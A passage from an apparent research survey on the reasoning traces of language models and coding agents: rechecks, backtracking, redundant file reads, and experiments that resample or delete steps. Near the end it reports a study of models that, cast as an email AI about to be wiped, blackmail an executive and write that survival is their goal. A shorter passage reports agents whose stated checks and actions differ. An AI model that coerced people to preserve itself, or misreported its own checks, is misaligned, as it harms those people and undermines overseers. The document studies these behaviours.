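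Lee and colleagues conclude that reflective operators help on hard problems and hurt performance on easy ones. The data don't establish either effect, because an earlier mistake may be what leads a model to reflect.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 500 traces from five models. In a regression that predicted correctness, the share of exploration in a trace had the largest negative coefficient (−0.54). Moving from exploration to monitoring (+0.41) or analysis (+0.31) was associated with correct answers, while moving directly to verification (−0.45) or the answer (−0.41) was associated with wrong ones. They suggest that checking an idea before it has become a clear hypothesis does little good. But the regression did not control for problem difficulty, and models may explore more and fail more on hard problems.

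Comparing only traces on the same problem removes the effect of difficulty. Lee and colleagues did this and measured how often a predictor ranked a correct trace above an incorrect one, where guessing would give 50%. Trace length scored 55% and the share of backtracking 59%. A classifier that used all the operators, their order and the opening phrases scored 70%.

Even this comparison doesn't control for which model wrote the trace. All 12 models attempted each problem, and some are better than others. Using the same features, the classifier could identify the model that wrote a trace 80% of the time, compared with 8% by guessing. Some of its success at predicting correct answers may therefore come from recognizing the stronger models. Comparing several attempts by one model at the same problem would remove this possibility.

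### Jumps over a tree of partial solutions

An operator label doesn't record which earlier step the model went back to. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does, by turning each trace into a path over a tree. Each node is a partial solution, and each branch ends in a complete or abandoned attempt. The path jumps between nodes, and each jump is a calculation, a verification or a backtrack. The model goes back to a node to check it when verifying, and to try something else from there when backtracking.

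In the Game of 24, for example, a player must make 24 from four numbers. Suppose the numbers are 3, 11, 11 and 12, and a model takes these steps:

1. It calculates 11 + 11 = 22, then 22 − 3 = 19, then 19 + 12 = 31, which is wrong.
2. It backtracks to 22, calculates 12 / 3 = 4, and gets 22 + 4 = 26, also wrong.
3. It backtracks to the start and calculates 11 / 11 = 1, then 3 − 1 = 2, then 2 × 12 = 24.
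4. It verifies the solution by going back to the original numbers and then to 24 again.

The model has made 12 jumps, two of which are verifications, so its verification rate is 17%. One of its three attempts was correct, a success rate of 33%.

If the model later worked out the same solution again as though it were new, the trace would count as "forgetting". The forgetting rate is the share of traces in which this happens at least once. The name is loose because the earlier result is still in the text. The measure applies only to complete or abandoned attempts, so a model could recalculate 11 + 11 many times without raising the forgetting rate.

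This method comes closest to counting returns, but the result also depends on the language model that builds the trees, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human inspectors judged about 80% of its trees for MATH-500 to be correct. For those problems, Gemini was instructed to record any general check as a jump to the start and back, even if the reasoning model had not redone any particular step, so some of the counted returns reflect only this rule.

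Zeng and colleagues compared five reasoning models, all of which showed some forgetting. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini Beta had similar accuracy, but R1 tried more solutions, further apart in the tree, while a larger share of Grok's attempts succeeded. All five models tried many more solutions in the Game of 24 than on MATH-500, where most problems have only one or two workable routes.

In the Game of 24, reasoning models were more accurate than the models they were built from because they made more attempts. The share of attempts that succeeded was similar. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts would include a correct one 83% of the time. The model must also recognize the correct attempt, which is easy here because checking it takes one line of arithmetic. Retrying helps less on problems where wrong answers are hard to distinguish from correct ones.

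### What shorter traces leave out

Long traces are expensive, so developers train models to write shorter ones. Li and colleagues examined three versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that different teams had trained this way: L1, ThinkPrune and a model by Arora and Zanette. The table shows how much each one cut compared with the original.

| Version | All tokens | Implement | Analyze | Explore | Verify |
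|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | −75% | −76% | −83% | −72% | −85% |
| ThinkPrune | −59% | −53% | −68% | −67% | −70% |
| Arora and Zanette | −46% | −42% | −44% | −64% | −53% |

All three cut verification by a larger percentage than they cut the trace overall. The sequence that best distinguished the original from both L1 and ThinkPrune was analyze, verify, analyze, which is a loop. Arora and Zanette's version kept more of the original's loops and cut exploration most. Training for brevity therefore doesn't always remove the same part of a trace first. The cuts also don't show that the lost checks were useless, because that depends on how often they would have changed an answer.

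Frontier models also differ widely in how much they branch. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports the width and depth of four frontier models' reasoning trees on mathematics problems. The width is the largest number of nodes at any one stage of the solution, and the depth is the number of the last stage reached. Each return to an earlier stage makes the tree larger by adding a node.

| Model | Median width | Median depth | Median nodes |
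|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 11 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 11 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 12 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.5 | 13 | 136 |

The solutions have about the same number of stages, but Sonnet 5's median tree has five times as many nodes as Astra's. According to *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Astra branches and revisits less and reaches a productive path more directly. The trees alone cannot confirm this because they contain only what the model wrote, and Astra may sometimes consider an alternative without writing it down. A model can switch answers without producing any text, as the one that reasons in internal numerical states did. Likewise, the models trained for brevity may check less, or they may just write down fewer of their checks.

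### What a shared vocabulary implies

Lee and colleagues take the seven operators as a sign that extended reasoning organizes itself into a common set of moves. The tasks may require these moves, since anyone who solves a hard problem has to read it, try something and draw conclusions, and labels that Schoenfeld devised for people also fit language models. But the similarity could also come from training, because the models learn from overlapping text and some learn from each other's traces. Two of the 12 models in *ReasonOps*, for instance, were trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, so the 12 are not independent cases.

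Labels chosen in advance can also exaggerate the similarity. An annotator with eight labels must give one of them to every sentence, so a move that people never make would get the nearest human label. A few broad labels also produce many matches by chance. Given how DeepSeek-R1's tokens are divided among the eight episode labels, two tokens picked at random have the same label about 25% of the time.

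Two traces can have the same sequence of labels but contain different reasoning. Suppose one model explores an idea, checks it and finds a mistake, then explores a different idea and verifies that. Another model explores an idea and confirms it, then explores and confirms the same idea again, learning nothing new. Both traces have the labels explore, verify, explore, verify, but only the second model returned to the same idea.

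Deriving the labels from the traces reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *ReasonOps* accepts only phrases that occur in at least three benchmarks, so it excludes from the start any move specific to one subject. Lee and colleagues also chose the number of groups. They tried six to eleven and kept seven, the number at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed best with the algorithm. Agreement was 0.69 for seven groups and 0.65 for nine, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

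We can learn more about where the moves come from by looking at differences between models. The *ReasonOps* classifier, which identifies the model that wrote a trace, mistook R1-Distill-Llama-70B for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B 41% of the time. These models have different base models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, but both were distilled from R1. Their shared style probably comes from R1's traces, although the classifier also used opening phrases and may have picked up on wording more than structure.

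Zeng and colleagues found that models can pick up the moves from examples in the prompt, without training. They put up to three of R1's traces into the prompts of DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. With each added trace, the two models' patterns of calculating, verifying and backtracking on MATH-500 became more like R1's. How they divided up the problems showed no clear trend, and their accuracy did not consistently improve.

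## Agents that go back to documentation and files

When an agent reopens a file, the software that runs it logs the command. Researchers can therefore count an agent's repeated actions without using a language model to label its sentences. Agents also differ from models working on mathematics because their environment can change between two visits to the same step. For example, a test that failed before an edit may pass when the agent runs it again.

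### How agents use documentation

*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) examines 557 real coding sessions that developers chose to share. The sessions contained 94,813 events, such as edits and test runs. Of these, 3,033 involved documentation, and 57% of sessions had at least one documentation event.

API references, which describe how to call a software library, made up only 2.3% of the documents the agents consulted. Files of instructions for agents made up 34%, and the agents' own working notes, such as plans, made up another 24%.

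After an agent read a document, its next action was another document read 27% of the time. Gao and Chen label 360 events as "revisits", but the label covers any two reads in a row, even of different documents. They did not separately count returns to the same document.

In the invented attempt B, the agent went back to the documentation after running a test. Agents seem to do this rarely after a failed test. Gao and Chen attributed only 7 of the 3,033 documentation events to one. After 2,034 failures of all kinds, agents responded first by reading code 31% of the time, retrying the same action 20% of the time and reading documentation 5% of the time. However, the logs covered only files in the project's repository, so these figures exclude anything agents looked up on websites.

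The sessions also all came from ordinary work on different tasks, so they can't show whether many runs of one task converge on the documentation. For now, that idea rests on informal observation. Suitable data exist. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analyzed 143,209 public runs, often several per task, but their categories don't separate documentation from other files.

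### Repeated file reads

Agents often read the same file more than once. *CORVUS* (2026) reports that 26% of the file reads by Claude Sonnet 4 on one coding benchmark were duplicates (834 of 3,207). It says agents typically reread a file because the earlier content was buried in a long prompt, the file had changed, or they were checking that an edit had worked. Rereading a changed file can provide new information, so some of the duplicate reads were useful.

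Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Interaction History into Execution State*, used a stricter count, in which a read was redundant only if the agent had already received those lines and the file had not changed since. They also built Ledger, a program that tracks what an agent has read and edited and adds an up-to-date index of this to every prompt. Ledger also intercepts redundant reads and searches and points the agent to the earlier output instead. If an agent reruns a test without editing anything first, Ledger adds a warning but lets the test run, since the agent may have a reason to repeat it.

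The table shows totals for 500 real bug reports from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

| | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 mini with Ledger | MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax M2.5 with Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant re-reads | 1,875 | 1,421 | 5,840 | 3,790 |
| Model calls | 10,171 | 8,986 | 30,219 | 20,566 |
| Bugs fixed | 281 | 321 | 379 | 405 |
| Total cost | $23.60 | $16.78 | $34.31 | $23.39 |

Without Ledger, both models made about one redundant re-read for every five calls. With it, they made fewer and fixed more bugs, so they evidently didn't need all those re-reads. But the drop in re-reads may not explain the higher success rate, because Ledger also warns about repeated commands and reminds the agent of its task and recent edits. When Wang and colleagues attached Ledger to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the number of fixed bugs rose from 374 to 391, although redundant re-reads fell by only 6%.

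The index alone cut MiniMax's calls by about 30%, while interception alone barely changed them. This suggests that agents repeat some work because they lose track of what they have done. With the index, the number of fixed bugs rose only from 379 to 385, which could be chance because each version attempted each bug only once.

Agents can make fewer repeated reads without checking their work less. *SWE-Trail* (2026) compares sets of 1,500 agent runs. Runs that drew on the history of earlier runs had fewer repeated reads, and a larger share of them included a check after the final edit.

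### Thinking about a check, making it and claiming it

In a mathematics trace, a model checks a sum by writing the calculation out again. An agent, however, can write about a check without making it. It can write that it should consult the documentation and never open it, or tell the user that it consulted the documentation when it relied only on what it learned in training.

A command log shows whether the agent opened the page, but opening it does not prove that the agent checked anything. A read can fail or return only part of a file, so Ledger records only the lines the agent received. The agent may also do nothing with the page. Gao and Chen found no sequence in which an agent explicitly checked its code against a document. Agents ran a test within three events of consulting documentation 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% elsewhere in the same sessions. They may have compared the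 code with the document in their reasoning, which the log would not show.

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) summarizes an earlier study by Bouzenia and Pradel, who compared the thoughts and actions of three coding agents. The thoughts and actions didn't match in 0.5–4.8% of steps, and these mismatches were strongly correlated with failure. The figure covers every kind of action, including any cases where an agent said it would check something but didn't. It doesn't measure false claims to the user, which would require comparing the agents' final messages with their logs.

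### Routines that recur across runs

In *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience*, Lei, Yan and colleagues (2026) extracted recurring steps from agents' runs and gave them back to the agents as tools. The agents worked on five kinds of task, including solving murder mysteries, scheduling meetings and deciding whether basketball trades follow the NBA's rules. The first version, from June 2026, was titled *Inducing Reasoning Primitives from Agent Traces*.

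For each kind of task, an agent first worked through a set of training problems, and the researchers kept only the runs that reached the right answer. A language model gave each thought or action in these runs a short label and merged labels with the same meaning. It then wrote up to five named routines based on the most common labels, each of which had at least three examples. When an agent calls a routine, a separate model call follows the routine's instructions. That call receives the original problem but not the agent's history, so it reads the problem afresh each time.

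Many of the routines look something up. Of the five from DeepSeek-V3's runs on the NBA task, four search the league's rulebook for a rule, a term, a section or an exception. This resembles many runs converging on the documentation, although the runs dealt with different problems. Fewer routines check something. One verifies the constraints on a meeting, and another, from Gemini 2.5 Flash's runs, verifies facts in a murder story.

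The two models' routines had similar functions but divided the work differently. For scheduling meetings, DeepSeek-V3's runs produced five routines and Gemini's produced one. The similarity fits the explanation that the task requires these steps, since anyone judging a trade has to find the relevant rule. But overlapping training text could also explain it, as it could for the operators in *ReasonOps*. Both methods also discard rare steps.

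The next table compares agents with and without the routines, averaged over the five kinds of task. The costs cover the whole test set for one kind of task, including extracting the routines if the agents used them.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without routines | 38.8% | 68.2% |
| Accuracy with routines | 67.4% | 77.7% |
| Cost without routines | $0.64 | $1.03 |
| Cost with routines | $5.23 | $3.63 |

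Reusing the steps therefore improved accuracy but did not save money. Much of DeepSeek-V3's cost increase came from the NBA task, but the average cost on the other four tasks also rose, from $0.51 to $1.23.

The content of the routines mattered, since Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 67.7% when Lei and colleagues replaced all the instructions with one generic sentence. An agent without routines is a fairly weak comparison, though. In repeated tests against Gemini writing a chain of thought, the routines clearly improved results on only two of the five tasks. All of this evidence concerns shared steps rather than returns.

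*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a similar extraction, which sorted 3,141 segments of agent traces into 35 clusters. The small number of clusters is weak evidence of repetition, because the user chooses that number when running K-means.

### Reasoning that the software discards

Within a single trace, a model can see everything it has written. Over a longer conversation, an agent may lose access to some of its earlier text, because software chooses what to include each time it calls the model. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* describes a conversation in which the user's messages and the model's replies carry over from one step to the next but the reasoning does not.

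Suppose an agent reads a page and concludes that a function's third argument is optional, but leaves this out of its reply. When the user asks a follow-up question, the software no longer shows the agent that conclusion, so the agent may sensibly look the argument up again. The log will show a return, but the software caused it, rather than any habit of the model.

Developers' documentation shows that the rules vary and have changed:

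- OpenAI keeps reasoning from all turns by default for GPT-5.6, where a turn is a user's message and the work that follows it. For earlier models, the default is to keep only the current turn's reasoning. Its guide also recommends sending reasoning back to the model after each tool call.
- Anthropic's *Extended thinking* told developers in 2025 that they could omit reasoning from previous turns, except when the model was using tools. The company's newer page, *Preserved thinking*, explains that Claude can build on earlier reasoning if the developer's code sends it back. Some changes of model still remove it. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, can't read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1.
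- DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* leaves earlier reasoning out of the next turn unless the model called a tool, in which case developers must send it back in every later turn. Xiaomi has a similar requirement for its MiMo models, and explains that the context is incomplete without the earlier reasoning.

Software can remove what the agent read as well as what it concluded. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that clears the oldest tool results from a long conversation and leaves a placeholder. If the agent needs the contents of a cleared file, it has to open the file again. Agents may also keep so many working notes because their context is limited. Gao and Chen suggest these notes could serve as a form of memory.

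It is less clear how many returns this causes. Roo Code's *Why Your Model Searches the Same Files Twice* (2025), a blog post from a company that makes a coding agent, attributes repeated file searches to discarded reasoning. It cites a gain of four to five percentage points on SWE-bench from keeping the reasoning, but does not compare the number of searches with and without it. Discarding reasoning between turns also can't easily explain the redundant re-reads that Wang and colleagues counted, because each of those runs started from a single task description and had no later user messages. However, some software may also drop reasoning between actions.

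### When a second check is worth its cost

An agent that can see all its earlier work may still have good reason to check it. A check is worthwhile if

reduction in the probability of error × loss from an error > cost of the check.

Suppose a remembered fact is wrong with probability 0.05, an error loses a reward of 1, and each check carries a penalty of 0.01. If one check cuts the risk to 0.005, it saves 0.045 on average and is clearly worthwhile. A second check can save at most the remaining 0.005, which is half the penalty. The table assumes that every check cuts the risk tenfold.

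| Checks | Remaining risk | Expected reward, minus the cost of checking | Expected reward if checks are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 0.9795 | 0.9995 |

If training rewards only the final answer, the last column applies and nothing discourages the second check. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained this way, except that it was also rewarded for format. The incentive to check again is also tiny, at 0.0045, or about one extra success in 220 runs. Even this estimate is generous, because rereading a page often won't catch a mistake that the first reading missed. A second check that changes nothing could still persist from earlier training.

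Real checks can cost much less than 0.01. In the runs without Ledger, each GPT-5 mini call cost about a quarter of a cent. If fixing a bug is worth a dollar, a second check at that price pays for itself when it cuts the risk of failure by about a quarter of a percentage point. Another check is also worth more once the file has changed. But the cost of many small checks adds up, and OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.5 guidance that high reasoning effort can lead to unnecessary searching when a task has weak stopping criteria or open-ended tool access.

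### Evidence about causes in agent logs

The effort setting has a large effect on checking. Badertdinov and Golubev compared runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at different effort levels in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. From the lowest level to the highest, the average number of actions rose from 31 to 54, and the share of runs in which the agent inspected the state of its work after its final edit, for example by listing its changes, rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. The model and tasks were the same, so differences in training or difficulty can't explain the increase, though training presumably taught the model how to respond to the setting.

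Equally successful models also differ in how much they check. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of models that ran in the same software and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. They used six measures, including the number of actions, the share spent exploring and the number of test runs. In 58 of the pairs, the two models differed reliably on at least three measures. When the researchers split one model's runs into two halves, the halves differed on that many measures less than 1% of the time. Task demands alone therefore don't determine how much an agent checks. But we can't tell from the log whether a model acquired its habits through imitation, rewards or imperfect learning.

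Links between repetition and failure are also hard to interpret. *Inside the Scaffold* cites studies in which failed runs were 12–82% longer than successful ones and contained repetitive cycles of actions. As with returns in mathematics traces, the repetition may be a symptom of trouble rather than its cause. Ledger provides better evidence because Wang and colleagues changed the agents' conditions instead of only observing them, but they changed several things at once.

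Gao and Chen planned to record the purpose of each documentation event. They dropped the category because an agent could open the same file for many reasons, and a log of its commands doesn't show which one applied.

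## Experiments that delete or resample steps

Researchers can test whether returning to a step makes a difference by changing one step of a trace, or one kind of step, and comparing what happens next.

### How resampling tests a step

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compare two steps from one trace on a competition geometry problem. In step 220 the model writes "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and in step 305 "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". Both read like ordinary re-checks. Du and colleagues resampled the trace 50 times from just before each step and 50 times from just after it. Step 220 did not change the share of correct answers, but step 305 raised it from about 52% to about 94% because it led the model to find a sign error in the position of one point.

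They call this change the advantage of the step:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the success rate of continuations from the partial trace s, and Q(s, a) is the success rate once step a has been added. For step 305 the advantage is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. In most of their analyses, "success" means reaching the answer that the original trace reached, whether or not it was right.

Fifty continuations give a rough estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is about 7 points, or about 10 for the difference between two such estimates. A trace can also have hundreds of steps, so testing each one separately would produce many false alarms. Du and colleagues instead assume that the success rate stays level for long stretches and occasionally jumps, which lets them pool the estimates within a stretch. They count a step as consequential if the jump exceeds 10 points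 with at least 95% probability, and they found such steps to be fairly rare.

An older method, which takes less compute, interrupts the model after each step and makes it answer immediately. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can mislead. Suppose a model decides to convert a number to decimal and then does the conversion. If interrupted right after the decision, it has no result yet and answers badly, so the researcher credits only the calculation. Resampling lets the model continue from the decision. If the calculation then follows almost every time, the researcher credits the decision.

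Bogdan and colleagues' own measure, counterfactual importance, adds a filter. When a model rewrites a trace from just before sentence S, it often produces S again in slightly different words, and such a run contains no information about what happens without S. They therefore keep only the runs whose replacement sentence, T, has a different meaning (a cosine similarity to S below the median). The importance of S is

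D[p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A)],

where p(A) is the distribution of final answers with S in place, p(A′ | T ≉ S) is the distribution when a different sentence replaces it, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D[p ‖ q] = Σ p log(p/q).

D is zero when the two distributions are identical. If half the answers are correct without the sentence and 90% are correct with it, D is 0.51 (using natural logarithms and assuming only two possible answers). If the share rises only from 50% to 52%, D is 0.0008. D doesn't show the direction of the change, so a "wait" that leads the model away from the right answer can score as high as one that leads it back.

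### Which sentences change the answer

Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem and resampled every sentence 100 times. Planning sentences and "uncertainty management", a category that includes backtracking, scored higher on importance than calculations and recalled facts. When they measured importance with forced answers instead, calculations scored highest.

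This is the best evidence so far that returning to a step can change a trace's final answer. But the main analysis covers only 20 traces, on problems chosen because the model sometimes solves them and sometimes fails. On a problem that the model always solves, no sentence could have much effect on the answer.

One trace, on the hex problem, contains a re-check that led to the right answer and a later one that only confirmed a number. The correct answer is 19, but the model first settled on 20. Its chance of a correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, where it decided to re-check. In sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal, and its chance of success rose sharply. The conversion gave 19. The model noticed the conflict with 20, re-checked the decimal value, found it correct, and then worked out that it had counted a leading zero.

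Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's access to one sentence at a time and measured how its predictions for later sentences changed. Blocking sentence 12 markedly changed the predictions for the sentence that noted the conflict and the one that explained it. Blocking the original decimal result changed the predictions for the sentences that verified it. So in this trace the returns drew on the earlier steps. But blocking puts a model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use, and across the 20 traces its results correlated only weakly with those of resampling (an average of 0.20).

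Du and colleagues found a partly similar pattern in the small model Qwen3-1.7B. With its reasoning mode on, calculations and uncertainty management were the steps most often consequential in correct traces. With the mode off, uncertainty management and self-checking ranked highest, although the model wrote few of either. The high rank of calculations conflicts with Bogdan and colleagues' result. Part of the reason may be that a model this small makes more arithmetic mistakes, so its calculations are less certain to be right.

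Useful returns are hard to identify by reading the trace. Du and colleagues prompted language models to identify the consequential steps and also trained a model to do this. The trained model did reasonably well on traces that ended in a wrong answer but poorly on those that ended in a correct one. Labeling a step "verify" therefore doesn't show whether the verification had any effect.

### Steps that come back after removal

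Deleting a sentence doesn't guarantee that its content stays out of the trace, because the model may write the same thing a few lines later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, turned this problem into a measure, which they call resilience. The procedure is:

1. Cut the trace just before the target sentence and let the model write a new continuation.
2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is most similar to the target.
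3. If the similarity is above a threshold, add one to the score, cut the trace just before that sentence and repeat.
4. Stop when no sentence is similar enough, or after a maximum number of rounds.

A sentence with a resilience of 4 came back four times before the model dropped the idea.

Resilience is the most direct measure of how strongly a model tends to produce a step, but it doesn't count returns. Once the researchers have cut a sentence, it is no longer in the model's context, so the model writes the idea as if for the first time. High resilience therefore means that many branches lead to the step, which makes it a shared step. It doesn't show whether the model would return to the step with the earlier visit still in context. The score may also depend on position, since a sentence near the start of a trace has more text after it that could contain a match.

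Resilience also leads to a stricter version of counterfactual importance, called counterfactual++. It compares the original outcomes only with runs in which the content never reappears:

D[p(A′ | T_j ≉ S for every later sentence j) ‖ p(A)].

Macar and colleagues tested both measures on a scenario that Anthropic researchers had designed. The model plays Alex, an AI that handles a company's email. Alex learns from the inbox that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, will wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. Models sometimes respond by threatening to expose him. Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, and resampled each sentence 100 times.

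Many of these traces contain statements such as "My primary goal is survival". Such self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models; they stopped reappearing after about one to four removals. Their counterfactual++ importance was also only about 0.001–0.003. With only two, evenly balanced outcomes, that would be a shift of two to four percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan scored higher. According to the ICLR 2026 abstract of *Thought Branches*, critical planning statements resist removal but have large effects once they are gone. In Macar and colleagues' conference slides, sentences that identify the affair as leverage also rank above self-preservation sentences on both measures.

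Only the strict measure showed this. On ordinary counterfactual importance, all the categories scored about the same, presumably because deleted plans often reappeared and had their usual effect.

However, the high score for plans partly results from how it is measured. The measure keeps only runs in which no plan to threaten Kyle appears, and those runs can hardly end in a threat, so a different outcome is almost guaranteed. The low score for self-preservation is more informative, since a model could easily write a threat without first saying it wants to survive. It still doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive, because the emails about the wipe remain in the prompt whatever the researchers delete, and Macar and colleagues point out that a model's internal state may not match its text.

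In a separate experiment, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. The word "wait" appeared 30% less often in the hinted traces, so the model questioned itself less when the prompt already supported an answer. The task-demand explanation predicts this if the hint made the model more certain. However, the hint pointed to a wrong answer, so the missing re-checks might have helped.

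### Re-checks that only confirm

Resampling every sentence takes a lot of compute, so studies that do it tend to cover few traces. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs less compute. They had GPT-5 read the traces of four open-weight models on competition mathematics. In many cases, about a third of the steps or more were reflective, meaning that the model commented on its own reasoning. The share was highest on MATH500, even though its problems are easier than the AIME's.

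GPT-5 then divided the reflective steps into "rethinks", which change the approach, and "rechecks", which verify an earlier result. In Qwen3-8B's traces, rechecks made up 40–58% of reflective steps. About 85–95% of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result.

That share depends on how researchers collect the rechecks. For a later experiment, Long and colleagues built a pool of 10,000 rechecks on older competition problems, only about 70% of which were confirmations. In both cases, GPT-5 also judged whether a recheck had found an error.

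The researchers tested whether the rechecks were useful by interrupting them. When a small classifier detected a sentence that begins a recheck, the software inserted a sentence stating that the result needed no further checking and that the model should move on. A selective version intervened only if more than 80% of the 30 most similar rechecks in the pool had been unnecessary. The table shows averages over five benchmarks.

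| Model | Accuracy: normal | All rechecks suppressed | Selective | Tokens: normal | All rechecks suppressed | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.95% | 79.56% | 81.43% | 11,361 | 10,071 | 10,386 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.66% | 64.21% | 65.78% | 8,386 | 7,467 | 7,736 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.91% | 81.21% | 83.48% | 10,293 | 8,988 | 9,379 |

Suppressing every recheck shortened the traces by 11–13% and lowered accuracy by 1.4–2.5 points. Selective suppression shortened them by 8–9% and left average accuracy within a point of normal. The changes on single benchmarks ranged from +4.2 to −2.9 points, so the small average gains for two of the models may well be due to chance. The abstract reports a reduction of up to 20.3% with accuracy maintained, but that figure comes from suppressing every recheck on MATH500, where Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Selective suppression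 shortened the traces there by 16.8%.

The wording of the inserted sentence mattered. When it was just "No need to check", the model often started another recheck immediately, sometimes repeatedly. Even a firm statement didn't always prevent rechecking. The tendency to recheck evidently persists despite a plain instruction to stop, at least when that instruction appears in the middle of the model's own text.

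### Re-checks as insurance

Rechecks can be useful even if most of them only confirm earlier steps. By the calculation for agents, a check is worth making whenever the risk it removes outweighs the resources it uses. A 10% success rate also isn't especially low. If a trace contains ten rechecks and each has an independent 10% chance of finding an error, about 65% of such traces will include at least one correction.

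The loss of accuracy under full suppression is the clearest sign that rechecks protect against errors. The loss probably understates their value, because the software did not suppress rechecks for three steps after each intervention. Some therefore got through, and a model that misses an error at one point may still catch it later.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how many extra tokens rechecking takes per additional correct answer. When Qwen3-8B could recheck freely, it used 1,290 more tokens per problem and its accuracy rose by 1.39 percentage points, which is about 93,000 tokens for each additional correct answer. The figures are about 77,000 for QwQ-32B and 38,000 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Each is equal to the length of four to eight whole traces. That is a lot for a homework problem, but very little if a wrong answer means a faulty bridge design. The selective results suggest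 that some of these tokens don't improve accuracy, since the software could predict which rechecks to skip.

Resampling can miss insurance value altogether. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* illustrates the general problem with a long multiplication. If a model can do the multiplication reliably, continuations from just before it succeed as often as continuations from just after it, even though the model still has to do this step.

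The same applies to a reliable re-check. Suppose a model makes a slip in 30% of its traces but always re-checks at the end and corrects it. Its success rate is 100% at every point in the trace, so the re-check has an advantage of zero, even though the success rate would be 70% without it.

For one of their main results, Du and colleagues sorted traces by how the chance of a correct answer changed along the way. Turning on Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning mode raised the share of traces whose chance stayed above 50% throughout from 24% to 61%, which accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. Du and colleagues conclude that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began to write, rather than recovering from more mistakes along the way. But the chance at the first step already reflects everything the model does afterward, so it can be high because the model reliably catches its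 later mistakes. They also left out traces of more than 600 steps, about a fifth of the total, which are likely to contain the most returns.

Damaging a trace on purpose is another way to test the insurance explanation. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disrupted models' own traces at fixed points with seven kinds of intervention and found that the models generally recovered. Recovery needn't involve returning to an earlier step, but it shows that these models can correct a trace that has gone wrong. In an undamaged trace, the same ability would mostly produce checks that find no errors.

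### The steps with "minimal causal impact"

*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that 30% to 60% of the thinking steps of leading open-source reasoning models had minimal causal impact on the models' answers to mathematics questions. The figure comes from *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), work the researchers later extended to newer models.

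Zhao and colleagues tested each step by slightly changing the numbers in it. They then made the model answer immediately and measured how far its confidence in its original answer had moved. They did this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed as well. The "True-Thinking Score" is the average size of the two effects:

TTS = ½(|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|).

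The second half of this score in effect tests whether a step can serve as a backup. Suppose a trace derives a result and later re-checks it correctly. If the derivation is intact, altering the re-check may change nothing, leaving the model's confidence in the right answer at, say, 98%. If the derivation is damaged, that confidence might be 60% with a correct re-check and 10% with a damaged one. The score is then ½(0 + 0.50) = 0.25. If the model instead follows the damaged derivation regardless of the re-check, both effects are zero.

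Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's.

These figures don't measure returns specifically, because most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations and only some were re-checks. A model can also write a correct re-check without using it. In some cases, a model correctly re-checked a damaged derivation but still gave the wrong answer. Adjusting the model's hidden states to make it rely more on the re-check fixed about half of these cases at best.

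The method probably underrates returns that change the model's direction. Like the forced answers that Bogdan and colleagues criticized, it gives the model no time to follow up. Interrupting the hex trace right after the decision to re-check would still give the answer 20. Edited text may also affect the model less than its own text does. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern barely changed the rate of blackmail, while similar sentences that the model produced at that point sometimes eliminated it.

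Zhao and colleagues also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and gave the shortened traces back to the model, which kept most of its accuracy. This shows that a model can read off an answer from a trace without those steps, which is easier than finding the answer without them.

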